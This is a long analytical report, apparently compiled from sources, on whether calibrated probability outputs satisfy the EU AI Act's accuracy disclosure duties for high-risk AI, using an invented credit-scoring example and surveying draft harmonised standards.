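# Does calibrated predictive uncertainty satisfy the EU AI Act's accuracy disclosure duties for high-risk AI?

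## High-risk AI, probability forecasts and the question between them

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, governs the sale and use of AI systems across the Union. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sorts systems by risk and places heavy duties on those it classes as "high-risk". It also bans a few practices, requires transparency for some other systems and leaves most alone. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, and its instructions for use must declare its level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

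Many high-risk systems produce probabilities, such as a 17% chance that a borrower will default, or ranges, such as a likely span for next year's medical costs, rather than yes-or-no answers. Statisticians have a well-developed test for whether such outputs are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. A company whose system passes may hope that this meets its duty to disclose accuracy. Whether it does depends partly on the law and partly on statistical measures that are easy to confuse.

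### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes by which a system can become high-risk. The first is through product safety law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product before sale. Some medical devices qualify this way. The second route is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The list is exhaustive, so a use that is merely similar to a listed one does not count.

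The guidelines are still a draft, which the European Commission published for comment on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they include worked examples for the uses relevant here. According to the draft, classification under Annex III depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and having a human review the output before a decision does not change that purpose. An exemption covers systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, but not if they profile people. Scoring individuals on their finances will normally count as profiling.

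The duties fall mainly on the *provider*, the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. A software firm that sells a credit-scoring model is a provider, and the bank that buys it is a deployer. A bank that builds a model for its own use is both. The provider makes most of the required disclosures in two documents. The *instructions for use* go to deployers and include the declared accuracy. The *technical documentation* is a fuller file that the provider keeps for the authorities.

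None of these duties applies yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It also removed machinery from the Annex I products to which the Act's accuracy duty applies directly. The machinery rules are to include equivalent requirements instead.

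The main reason for the delay was that national authorities and the *harmonised standards* were not ready. Harmonised standards are European technical standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. The two bodies responsible for the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026.

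If a provider has lawfully placed at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties do not apply to that model until its design changes significantly. A credit-scoring model launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Which probability forecasters the Act reaches

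Here, a *probability forecaster* is any system that outputs a probability, a distribution, an interval or a set of possible outcomes rather than a single answer. The Act has no such category. Its definition of an AI system includes "predictions" among the possible outputs, and the rules that apply to a system depend on what its predictions are for.

Credit scoring is the clearest case. Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or to establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. The score may be a number, a ranking or a label. On the European Commission's reading, a credit agency's scoring system is high-risk even when someone else acts on the scores, such as a landlord or a telephone company that uses them to turn people away.

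Whether a model that predicts default is high-risk depends on what it is used for and whom it scores. Its mathematics and the quality of its probabilities don't determine whether the provider has to declare anything. A bank's model is not high-risk if it estimates default probabilities only to calculate how much capital the bank must hold. It becomes high-risk if the bank also uses it to decide on loan applications, even though the output and the data may be the same. A model that scores only companies is not high-risk, and neither is one that only sets the interest rate, provided it is separate from the system that assesses the borrower.

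Life and health insurance make up the other large group. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in both, and the draft guidelines give an example of each kind of forecast. A life insurer's system uses an applicant's age, health, habits and occupation, together with mortality tables, to estimate the probability of death within a given period. A health insurer's system predicts the expected yearly medical cost of a risk group, which becomes the basis of the premium. Annex III does not list car and home insurance, even when the models are similar.

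An ordinary weather forecast, perhaps the most familiar probability forecast, is normally not high-risk, because no use in Annex III corresponds to it. The nearest listed use is the dispatch of emergency services, where the Commission's test is whether the system is linked to dispatch. A system that monitors weather or models how a wildfire might spread is general forecasting and is not high-risk. If the wildfire system also sends out fire crews automatically, or recommends where to put them, it is high-risk. The guidelines also consider an intermediate case, a system that interprets weather risk so that officials can position crews in advance. They place it within the listed use but exempt it as preparatory work, because human analysts evaluate and confirm the priorities.

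### A lender's model

This report uses one invented example throughout. A provider sells a model that estimates a loan applicant's chance of default. A lender runs it on 10,000 applicants, and it gives 2,000 of them a 17% chance and the other 8,000 a 2% chance. If those probabilities are right, the lender should expect the following:

| Stated chance of default | Applicants | Expected to default | Expected to repay |
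|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 2,000 | 340 | 1,660 |
| 2% | 8,000 | 160 | 7,840 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |

Overall, 5% should default. Real models produce many more than two scores, but two are enough to show what the basic terms mean.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The lender's model is calibrated if about 340 of the 2,000 applicants with a 17% score default, and about 160 of the 8,000 with a 2% score. If 250 people defaulted in each group, the total would still be 500, but the model would be miscalibrated because the default rates would be 12.5% and about 3%.

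*Discrimination*, in the statistical sense, is how well forecasts separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. (The Act uses the word to mean unfair treatment.) The lender's model discriminates fairly well: the 20% of applicants with the higher score include 68% of the expected defaulters. A model that gave every applicant a 5% chance of default would be just as well calibrated but would not discriminate at all.

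An *error rate* is the share of cases of a given kind that a decision rule gets wrong at a stated threshold. Suppose the lender refuses everyone whose score is 10% or more. It turns away 1,660 of the 9,500 people who would repay, a false positive rate of about 17.5%, and lends to 160 of the 500 who would default, a false negative rate of 32%. Raising the threshold to 20% leaves the model and its probabilities unchanged, but the lender then refuses nobody, so the false positive rate falls to zero and the false negative rate rises to 100%.

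*Coverage* is the share of cases in which the true outcome falls inside the forecast interval or set. If a health insurer's system states a cost range for each of 1,000 customers, and the actual cost falls within the range for 900 of them, coverage is 90%. A system can have high coverage and still be useless. One that answered "will repay" for all of the lender's applicants would cover 95% of them but would not help the lender choose among them. *Conformal prediction*, a method that uses held-out cases to turn any model's outputs into intervals or sets with a chosen average coverage, is popular because it needs few assumptions about the model. But it relies on *exchangeability*, the assumption that the held-out cases and the future ones could swap places in the sequence without changing their joint distribution.

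The word "uncertainty" covers two quantities that are easy to confuse in a provider's file. *Predictive uncertainty* is what the system states about one case, such as a 17% chance that an applicant will default. *Measurement uncertainty* applies to a reported performance figure, because the provider estimated that figure from a finite test set. If 340 of 2,000 test applicants default, the observed rate is 17%, with a 95% margin of roughly 1.6 percentage points either way. If the provider had tested only 200 such applicants and 34 had defaulted, the rate would be the same but the margin would be about 5 points. More test data reduces measurement uncertainty but not predictive uncertainty, because the applicant's chance of default is still 17% however many other applicants are tested.

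Finally, all of these figures describe the data on which the provider tested the system. *Distribution shift* is a change between those data and the cases on which the system is used. If a recession doubles defaults among the lender's applicants but their scores stay the same, a model that was calibrated in testing is no longer calibrated.

### What the provider would like to be true

Suppose the default rates in testing are close to the 17% and 2% that the lender's model predicted for the two groups. If the model's probabilities are right on average, has the provider disclosed the system's accuracy and errors?

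There is a reasonable case that calibrated probabilities satisfy the disclosure duties, because they already contain information about the system's errors. If a score of 17% is calibrated, about one in six applicants with that score will default. A lender that also knows how many applicants receive each score can calculate the expected false positives and false negatives at any threshold, as above. This is far more information than a single percentage of correct decisions would provide. A provider that sells only probabilities and leaves the threshold to the lender can also argue that the resulting errors are the lender's choice rather than a property of the system.

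The single percentage would be a poor substitute. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that never detected it could score about as well. The lender's case is worse, because approving everybody is "correct" for 95% of applicants, while refusing those with a 17% score is correct for only about 82%, although most lenders would think the second policy better informed. The same paper also shows why the provider cannot simply swap one statistic for another. Accuracy in machine learning means the share of correct predictions, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the Act as using the word more broadly, to mean how well the system performs the task it was designed for, given the risks of getting it wrong.

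The case for yes looks incomplete against that broader idea, even on the provider's own assumptions. Calculating the errors required the number of applicants at each score as well as the calibration result, and a provider could publish only the calibration result. The provider of the model that gives everyone 5% could also publish a perfect calibration result, but its customers couldn't use it to identify the riskier applicants. Averages can also hide differences between people with the same score. The 2,000 applicants at 17% might consist of 1,000 whose true rate is 30% and 1,000 whose true rate is 4%. The average would still be 17%, so the model would be calibrated in the ordinary sense. If the second thousand share an age group or a neighbourhood, the lender will refuse them based on a figure more than four times their true rate.

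The 17.5% and 32% error rates above are expectations derived from the model's own probabilities. A provider could instead apply the threshold to test cases and count the mistakes. The two methods should agree to within measurement uncertainty while the model stays calibrated on those cases. If the model loses calibration, the derived rates will be wrong along with the probabilities, and only a count of actual outcomes will reveal this.

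## What the Act requires providers to disclose about accuracy and error

Articles 11, 13 and 15 and Annex IV of the Act set out the duties to disclose accuracy, and Article 9 governs the testing that produces the figures. A lender who buys the default model sees only part of the required information. The provider puts the rest in a file for the authorities and, for some products, for a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has authorised.

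| Provision | Who receives the information | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15(3) | Deployers, in the instructions for use | "levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" |
| Article 13(3)(b)(ii) | Deployers, in the instructions for use | The tested and expected accuracy, and circumstances that may affect it |
| Article 13(3)(b)(v) | Deployers, "when appropriate" | Performance for "specific persons or groups of persons" |
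| Article 13(3)(b)(vii) | Deployers, "where applicable" | Information that helps them interpret the output and use it properly |
| Annex IV, point 2(g) | Authorities and notified bodies, in the technical documentation | Test procedures, test data, metrics and signed test reports |
| Annex IV, point 3 | Authorities and notified bodies, in the technical documentation | Overall expected accuracy, and accuracy for persons or groups |
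| Annex IV, point 4 | Authorities and notified bodies, in the technical documentation | Why the performance metrics suit the system |
| Article 9(8) | Nobody directly, but the results enter the technical documentation | Tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" |

The Digital Omnibus changed when these duties start but hardly changed their content. Before the Omnibus was finally adopted, the law firm William Fry saw no material change in the substance of the duties, as it wrote in *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*. The Omnibus does simplify the technical documentation for small and medium-sized firms and for "small mid-caps", the next size up, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes.

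### What goes to deployers

Article 15(1) requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. This duty concerns how the provider builds the system, and it applies even if nobody asks for an accuracy figure. Article 15(2) requires the Commission, rather than providers, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, though Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone is developing such benchmarks.

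Article 15(3) sets out the disclosure duty in one sentence, which covers both a level of accuracy and a metric. A provider can easily supply one without the other. For example, "the model is calibrated" describes a property without giving a level, while a lender told that the model is "95% accurate" has to guess what the provider counted.

Article 13(3)(b)(ii) requires the instructions to give both the accuracy against which the provider "tested and validated" the system and the accuracy that "can be expected". The expected accuracy is a forecast, and a good test result on loans from years of low unemployment does not by itself support a forecast for next year. The provider must also disclose "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect the expected accuracy, so a provider who knows that a recession would worsen the model's calibration has to tell the lender.

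Under point (vii), the instructions must also, where applicable, help deployers interpret the output and use it appropriately. A lender can do little with a 17% chance of default without knowing what counts as a default, what period the figure covers, and what kind of applicant it holds for. The lender also needs to know whether about 17 in 100 applicants with that score default. The provider of a probability forecaster probably can't meet this duty without saying something about calibration. Point (vii) is the closest the Act comes to a calibration requirement, although the Act doesn't use the word.

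Point (v) concerns performance for specific persons or groups, and it is open to argument whether "specific persons" reaches individuals.

*Recital 74* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act urges providers to inform deployers clearly, "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements". A recital creates no duty of its own, though it guides courts in interpreting the articles, but Article 13(2) is binding and requires the information to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". A true statement about calibration can still mislead. Calling the model that gives everyone 5% perfectly calibrated would be correct but incomplete under Article 13(2). This completeness requirement is a stronger textual argument against a calibration-only declaration than anything in Article 15.

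### The file for the authorities

Under Article 11, the provider must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists its contents. Point 2(g) requires the metrics used to measure accuracy, a description of the test data, a check for potentially discriminatory impacts, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Point 3 requires the overall expected accuracy "in relation to its intended purpose" and the degrees of accuracy for the persons or groups on whom the deployer will use the system. Point 3 omits the 
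words "when appropriate", which soften the matching duty towards deployers, but the whole annex applies only "as applicable to the relevant AI system". Point 4 requires the provider to explain why its performance metrics suit the system. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, neither the Act nor any existing technical standard prescribes the form of that explanation.

In most cases, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance. An authority might therefore not read the technical documentation until it has a reason to, and the lender has no general right to see it. Calibration results that appear only in that documentation do not help satisfy Article 15(3).

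Article 9(8) governs the tests behind both documents. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The Act does not define "probabilistic thresholds". Because the sentence is about testing, the phrase more naturally means pass marks that the provider sets in advance. It could also mean cut-offs on the system's output, such as the 10% score above which the lender refuses an applicant.

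For the default model, such a pass mark might be that the observed default rate in each score group is within two percentage points of the stated rate, with 95% confidence. If exactly 17% of the test applicants with that score default, a sample of 2,000 is enough to show that the model passes, but a sample of 200 is not. On either reading, Article 9(8) applies to every kind of system. It does not require a system to output probabilities, and outputting them is not enough to comply.

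### Error rates under other names

The phrase "error rate" does not appear in the European Commission's published text of Article 15, or in the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15(4) does use the word "errors", but it concerns robustness, meaning how well a system copes with errors, faults or inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings. A corrupted income field in a loan application is an error of this kind, but refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it is not, if the model worked as designed.

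The Act covers error rates through its general wording. A false positive rate is a metric of accuracy, so Article 15(3) covers it whenever it is "relevant", and point 4 of Annex IV requires the provider to justify its choice of metrics. If lenders use a model to approve or refuse people, its provider would struggle to justify leaving out the share of good borrowers it would turn away. The opening words of Article 13(3)(b) also require the provider to describe the system's "limitations of performance", which surely include missing 32% of defaulters at a cut-off of 10%.

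Article 9, on risk management, also requires the provider to estimate and evaluate the risks of its system, and the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A creditworthy person who can't get a loan is harmed. To estimate the probability of that harm, the provider has to work out how often the system leads to it, which is effectively an error rate.

The provider's argument that the lender picks the threshold has some force, because a false positive rate can only be calculated for a specific threshold. The argument is weaker if the provider recommends a threshold, builds one into the software or uses one in its sales demonstrations. That threshold is then part of the use the provider intends, and its error rates belong in the declaration. A provider who leaves the choice open can still report the error rates at several plausible thresholds. The Act doesn't say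 this explicitly, but it follows fairly directly from the duty to help deployers use the output appropriately.

### What "accuracy" means in the Act

The Act never defines accuracy. The clearest explanation of the term is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025) 3871, which asks the standards bodies CEN and Cenelec to write the harmonised standards. The Commission tells them to understand accuracy as the "capability of the AI system to perform the task" for which its makers designed it, and not to confuse this with "statistical accuracy", the share of correct answers, which is only one of several possible metrics. It also asks for standards under which providers select, declare, and reliably measure and validate their metrics, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

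The Commission wrote this definition for the people drafting the standards, and it does not bind courts. However, the Act's own definitions support much the same reading. Article 13 lists accuracy among the facts about a system's performance, and Article 3(18) defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) concludes that accuracy in the Act means performance in this broad sense. That may be slightly too broad, because Article 15(2) mentions accuracy and robustness and then "any other relevant performance metrics", which suggests that accuracy is only one part of performance. On either reading, a metric is judged by how well it reflects the system's ability to achieve its purpose.

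How well calibration measures the default model's performance depends largely on how one describes the model's task. If the task is to estimate the chance of default, calibration measures performance directly but incompletely, since the model that assigns everybody a 5% chance is also calibrated. If the task is to help a lender decide whom to approve, wrong refusals and missed defaults matter at least as much as calibration.

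The provider has some freedom in describing the system's intended purpose, but it can't choose a description just to suit its best performance figure. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by what the provider says in the instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales materials. A provider that advertises fewer bad loans will struggle to argue that its product only estimates probabilities.

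### Four choices behind a declared figure

If accuracy depends on a system's purpose, someone has to turn that purpose into numerical requirements. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices this involves: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what level to accept. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each looks technical but contains a judgement about whose errors matter. Their running example is melanoma detection, but the same choices arise for the default model.

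Choosing a metric means deciding how bad each kind of error is. The share of correct answers counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. One remedy is to multiply one kind of error by a weight. Suppose the lender counts each missed default as *U* times as bad as each wrongful refusal. Refusing everyone with a 17% score produces 1,660 wrongful refusals and 160 missed defaults, for a weighted total of 1,660 + 160*U*. Approving everyone produces 500 missed defaults, for a weighted total of 500*U*. Refusing is the better policy only if 1,660 + 160*U* is less than 500*U*, so *U* must be above about 4.9. The model and its calibration are the same under both policies, so the choice between them depends on the weight. The paper notes that even assuming such a weight exists can be controversial, because it measures one person's harm in terms of another's.

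Most systems need more than one metric, so the provider must also decide whether to combine them. Of the 2,000 applicants the lender refuses, 17% would have defaulted (the *precision* of the refusals). Those refusals catch 68% of all defaulters (the *recall*). The F1 score, a popular way to combine the two, is about 27%, but readers cannot tell from it which kind of mistake is common. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that the Act explicitly calls for separate figures for persons and groups but not for separate metrics, and they suggest that the same reasoning may apply to metrics. Reporting each metric separately would make the provider's declaration clearer with little extra effort.

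The measurement choice is about the test data and the margin of error. The test set has to represent the people on whom the deployer will use the system. Developers often try to ensure this by *stratified sampling*, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in each subset of the data. This becomes difficult with several characteristics, because a test set can contain the right shares of women and of older applicants but still have too few older women to reveal a problem.

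At this stage, the paper recommends *bootstrapping* to estimate the uncertainty that comes from the test data. The provider draws many new test sets at random from the original one, calculates the metric on each, and checks how much it varies. For the uncertainty of the model itself, the paper suggests conformal prediction, which produces intervals that the provider can aggregate over the test set. These intervals express predictive uncertainty, not the measurement uncertainty that the bootstrap estimates, so wide intervals on individual cases do not on their own show how far off the declared accuracy figure might be.

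The last choice is what level of accuracy counts as "appropriate". Human performance is an obvious benchmark, but that could mean the average professional or the best one. The appropriate level also depends on the system's role. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, a melanoma detector that replaces dermatologists' check-ups would have to outperform dermatologists, while one that supplements visits to a general practitioner might not need to.

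*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) proposes a more definite rule, which no authority has adopted. A system would normally have to match the average accuracy of humans at the task, or that of a commonly used non-AI system if it is higher. Other AI systems would enter the comparison only once their level of accuracy had become established. A less accurate system could still go on the market if its provider showed that the benefits to society outweighed the risks. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among those that supported the project or contributed to it.

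Calibration alone would do little to help a provider comply with a rule like Schnurr's. Loan officers mostly approve or refuse loans without stating a probability, so their calibration can't be measured. To compare the model with them, the provider would have to apply a threshold to the model's probabilities and count the mistakes made by the model and by the loan officers.

### Whether the Act requires uncertainty estimates

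Views differ on whether uncertainty estimates are legally necessary, one permitted way of meeting the duties, or a useful supplement. The text of the Act gives little help at first sight, because Articles 9, 11, 13 and 15 and Annex IV do not mention predictive uncertainty, calibration or confidence intervals.

The boldest claim that the Act requires uncertainty information appears in the documentation of calibrated_explanations, an open-source Python library that adds probability intervals and explanations to a model's predictions. Its guide to the AI Act says that accuracy metrics alone do not satisfy the Act and that the Act requires "precisely this per-instance, traceable, uncertainty-aware information". The guide's compliance checklist marks Article 15 as "Covered", based on a comparison of the system's stated coverage with the coverage it achieves.

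The guide is right that accuracy metrics alone are not enough, because Articles 13 and 14 also require information that helps people interpret and oversee the system. That doesn't mean the information must be an interval for each case. The guide also places the accuracy declaration in the technical documentation, whereas Article 15(3) places it in the instructions for use. A provider who followed the guide exactly could therefore fail to give its customers the required declaration.

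The guide's sample code, which is meant to measure coverage on validation cases, has a more basic problem. For each case, it checks whether the model's probability for the true outcome lies inside the model's own interval around that probability. If the model gives an applicant a 17% chance of default, with a range from 12% to 23%, and the applicant defaults, the code checks that 17 lies between 12 and 23. A bad model would pass this check as easily as a good one, so the result should be close to 100% either way and contains no information about accuracy. The guide does warn prominently that it doesn't guarantee compliance.

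Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024), in *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*, make a more careful case. They write about general-purpose models such as large language models, including those that become part of high-risk systems. They argue that uncertainty estimation "should be a required component" of models in real-world use and that it "could fulfill several requirements" of the Act. Both phrases describe what the law or its standards might come to require, not what the text requires now. The paper lists a use for uncertainty estimation under each of Articles 9 to 15, such as recording calibration plots in the technical documentation or logging the model's confidence. But the four items it selects from Annex IV do not include the passages on accuracy metrics or degrees of accuracy.

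Under Article 15 they propose uncertainty as a "per-sample proxy" for accuracy. Wrong predictions should come with low confidence, so that a person can set a threshold and examine the doubtful ones. This works when a model's mistakes cluster in cases that it finds unfamiliar. It works less well for the default model. Of the 8,000 applicants with a 2% score, 160 will default, and the model will have been 98% confident that each of them would repay. Nothing has gone wrong, because that is how a calibrated 2% behaves. But a check of the least confident predictions would miss all 160, so the provider still has to count errors across the whole test set. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova themselves acknowledge that wrong predictions can carry high certainty, that the quality of the estimates has no guarantee when the data shift, and that the methods do not directly address bias. (The "dilemma" of their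 title is about computing costs, which can push a large general-purpose model into a stricter legal category. It hardly arises for a credit model.)

Frohnapfel and colleagues treat uncertainty estimation as one technical option among others. They prefer *predictive multiplicity*, in which the provider trains many models of similar overall accuracy and checks how often they disagree about the same person. They present this as one possible way to comply and point out that calibrated models can disagree with each other. If the 2,000 applicants whom one model puts at 17% are really 1,000 people at 30% risk and 1,000 at 4%, a second model that separates the two groups is also calibrated. At a 10% threshold, however, the second model accepts the 1,000 low-risk people whom the first refuses. The lender could not detect this conflict from either model's calibration results.

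The Act's open wording supports treating calibration and coverage as permitted metrics. Article 15(3) refers to "relevant accuracy metrics" without listing any, and in the Commission's standardisation request, the share of correct answers is just one candidate. A provider can therefore declare a calibration error or a coverage rate as one of its metrics if it can explain the choice under point 4 of Annex IV, but it can't assume that a permitted metric is sufficient.

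Schnurr's analysis suggests that calibrated uncertainty would supplement the required accuracy information rather than replace it. Schnurr divides the required information into performance, risks, and aids to interpreting the output, and suggests that performance information can generally also aid interpretation, but doesn't suggest the reverse. An interval beside each prediction may help a loan officer interpret it, but it doesn't show the lender how well the system performs overall.

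Separating a stated probability from a test of stated probabilities resolves much of the disagreement. Article 15(3) requires the provider to supply the system with a statement about it. The 17% that the model gives an applicant can't be that statement, however good it is, because it concerns one person and the lender sees it only after buying the system. The finding that 340 of 2,000 test applicants with a 17% score defaulted is a fact about the system, so it can be part of the statement. If the system forecasts probabilities, the statement probably has to include such a finding, because the provider has a duty to help deployers interpret the output. For a system that gives only yes-or-no answers, the case for a general requirement to estimate uncertainty is weak.

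### Missing guidance and possible fines

Official guidance could settle some of this. Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, but the draft guidelines it published in May 2026 deal only with which systems are high-risk. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) mentions that further guidelines will follow to make compliance easier, but none on the accuracy duty appear to have come out by early December 2026. There is also no harmonised standard on accuracy yet. According to the European Parliament, the only harmonised standard published by October 2026 concerns quality management.

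Under Article 99, a provider that gets the declaration wrong risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to an authority's request can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two amounts applies in each case. Authorities can also order a provider to correct a system or withdraw it from the market, which may be a greater threat to a company with only one product.

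## What standards bodies and regulators say about uncertainty

The AI Act requires providers to declare accuracy but leaves the methods of measuring it mostly to technical standards. The European standard on accuracy does not exist yet, even as a public draft, so providers cannot use it to check whether a calibration result or a margin of error belongs in the declaration. Several other documents cover uncertainty in detail, but following them currently gives a provider no legal protection.

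### How a standard acquires legal effect

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission. For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. The national members comment on each draft at a stage called the *enquiry* and normally hold a formal vote on the final text. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the Act and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

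A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the European Commission cites it. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this presumption as a shift in the burden of proof. If a cited standard set a minimum size for test sets and the default model's provider had met it, an authority that still considered the accuracy figure unreliable would have to prove that the figure fell short of the Act. Without a cited standard, the provider has to make the case for its own test. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the quality management standard EN 18286 as published in July 2026, but a provider can't rely on it for a presumption until the Commission cites it.

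Following a standard is voluntary, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, and a provider who follows one remains responsible for meeting the Act itself. The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. Under the European Commission's standardisation request, each standard must include an Annex Z that matches its clauses to provisions of the Act and lists any relevant requirements the standard leaves out. If a standard defines a term differently from the Act, the Act's definition prevails.

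No single standard will cover the whole accuracy declaration, because the request assigns different articles to different standards. The accuracy standard supports Article 15(3), a transparency standard covers the instructions for use under Article 13, and a risk management standard covers the tests under Article 9. The request includes no separate standard for the technical documentation, which CEN and CENELEC are asked to cover in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management. A provider could therefore have a presumption of conformity for its choice of metrics and still have to prove that its instructions explain a 17% score clearly enough.

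### What the Commission wants from the accuracy standard

The request's section on accuracy is four paragraphs long and does not mention uncertainty. It requires providers to select, declare, measure and validate their metrics, and calls for tools and metrics specific to certain kinds of system "where justified". The requirement most relevant to uncertainty is that providers "reliably measure" accuracy. A default rate of 17% measured on 200 applicants is far less certain than the same rate measured on 2,000. A standard that treated the two results alike would hardly ensure reliable measurement, so there is a good argument that the request calls for some treatment of measurement uncertainty.

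The argument is weaker for predictive uncertainty, which fits better in the transparency standard. That standard must cover all of Article 13, including the information deployers need to interpret the output.

The request also requires standards to reflect the "state of the art", which the Commission defines as well-developed techniques that practitioners accept as good practice, not necessarily the latest research. Ordinary calibration tests easily meet this definition, but some recent variants of conformal prediction might not.

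The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, gave more detail in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief published shortly after the Act's adoption. According to the brief, the accuracy standard should give providers explicit criteria for choosing metrics, thresholds and benchmarks. It should also specify how to measure accuracy reliably, how to report it following best practice, and what evidence to document and in how much detail. The brief's entry on accuracy doesn't mention uncertainty either, although confidence intervals would be an obvious candidate for good reporting practice.

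How specific the standard can be is open to dispute. The JRC wants clear requirements that an assessor can verify, and warns against ones that are "overly abstract or open". A document that contains only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard to deal mainly with procedure and leave the difficult choices to providers. They argue that European standards bodies usually avoid hard normative questions, and that scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses.

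Their prediction seems more likely to be right, since the JRC itself concedes that standards may be unable to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every system. If they are right, the standard will not specify how well calibrated a credit model must be, and the provider will have to choose a limit and justify it.

### The accuracy standard so far

CEN and CENELEC originally planned to cover accuracy in the draft European standard prEN 18229-2, the second part of a series called "AI trustworthiness framework". In May 2025 this part was titled "Accuracy and robustness", according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. The committee later split the two subjects, and robustness became Part 5. By July 2026, Portail Qualité listed Part 1 on logging, Part 2 on transparency and Part 3 on human oversight, and its list of major projects included no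 general standard on accuracy. On 4 August 2026, DIN opened a project for prEN 18229-4, "Accuracy".

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public draft of prEN 18229-4 and no published list of its contents. DIN's page gives little more than the start date and the responsible committees, and omits the standard's development stage. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from StandICT.eu, an EU-backed initiative that supports standards experts, includes a short abstract of the standard that describes its scope as "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for accuracy of AI systems" in all sectors. This public information does not show whether the standard will require calibration tests, coverage figures or confidence intervals.

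DIN lists prEN 18229-2:2026 for order from January 2027 under the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract on the same page describes a standard on transparency, so anyone looking for the accuracy draft could easily buy the wrong one. The transparency draft could still be useful to the provider of a probability forecaster, because it should show how the committee understands the duty to help deployers interpret an output.

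The accuracy part is late even compared with the rest of the series. The logging part reached its enquiry on 28 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, more than two months before DIN opened the accuracy project. The Commission's request set a deadline of 31 August 2025 for all the standards and expires on 28 February 2027. The Commission replaced an earlier request in 2025 partly because of delays, so it may well extend this one.

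According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote on an AI standard if the enquiry goes well, and deal with the enquiry's comments in the next version. If they do this for Part 4, anyone who wants a clause on margins of error will need to get it into the draft before the enquiry or wait for the second edition.

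In the meantime, a provider preparing for December 2027 has to justify its metrics directly from the Act. It can borrow definitions from other drafts, but it still bears the burden of proof.

### Calibration in the computer vision draft

One draft European standard, prEN 18281 on the evaluation of computer vision systems, already includes a calibration metric. CEN and CENELEC sent the draft to enquiry in March 2026. Its text, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defines about 40 metrics, including *expected calibration error*, a weighted average of the gaps between a model's confidence and its observed accuracy. The evaluator calculates this error by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, and has to state the number of bins. The draft puts this last requirement in a note, but drafting rules for standards don't normally allow requirements in notes, so the committee may have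 to move it.

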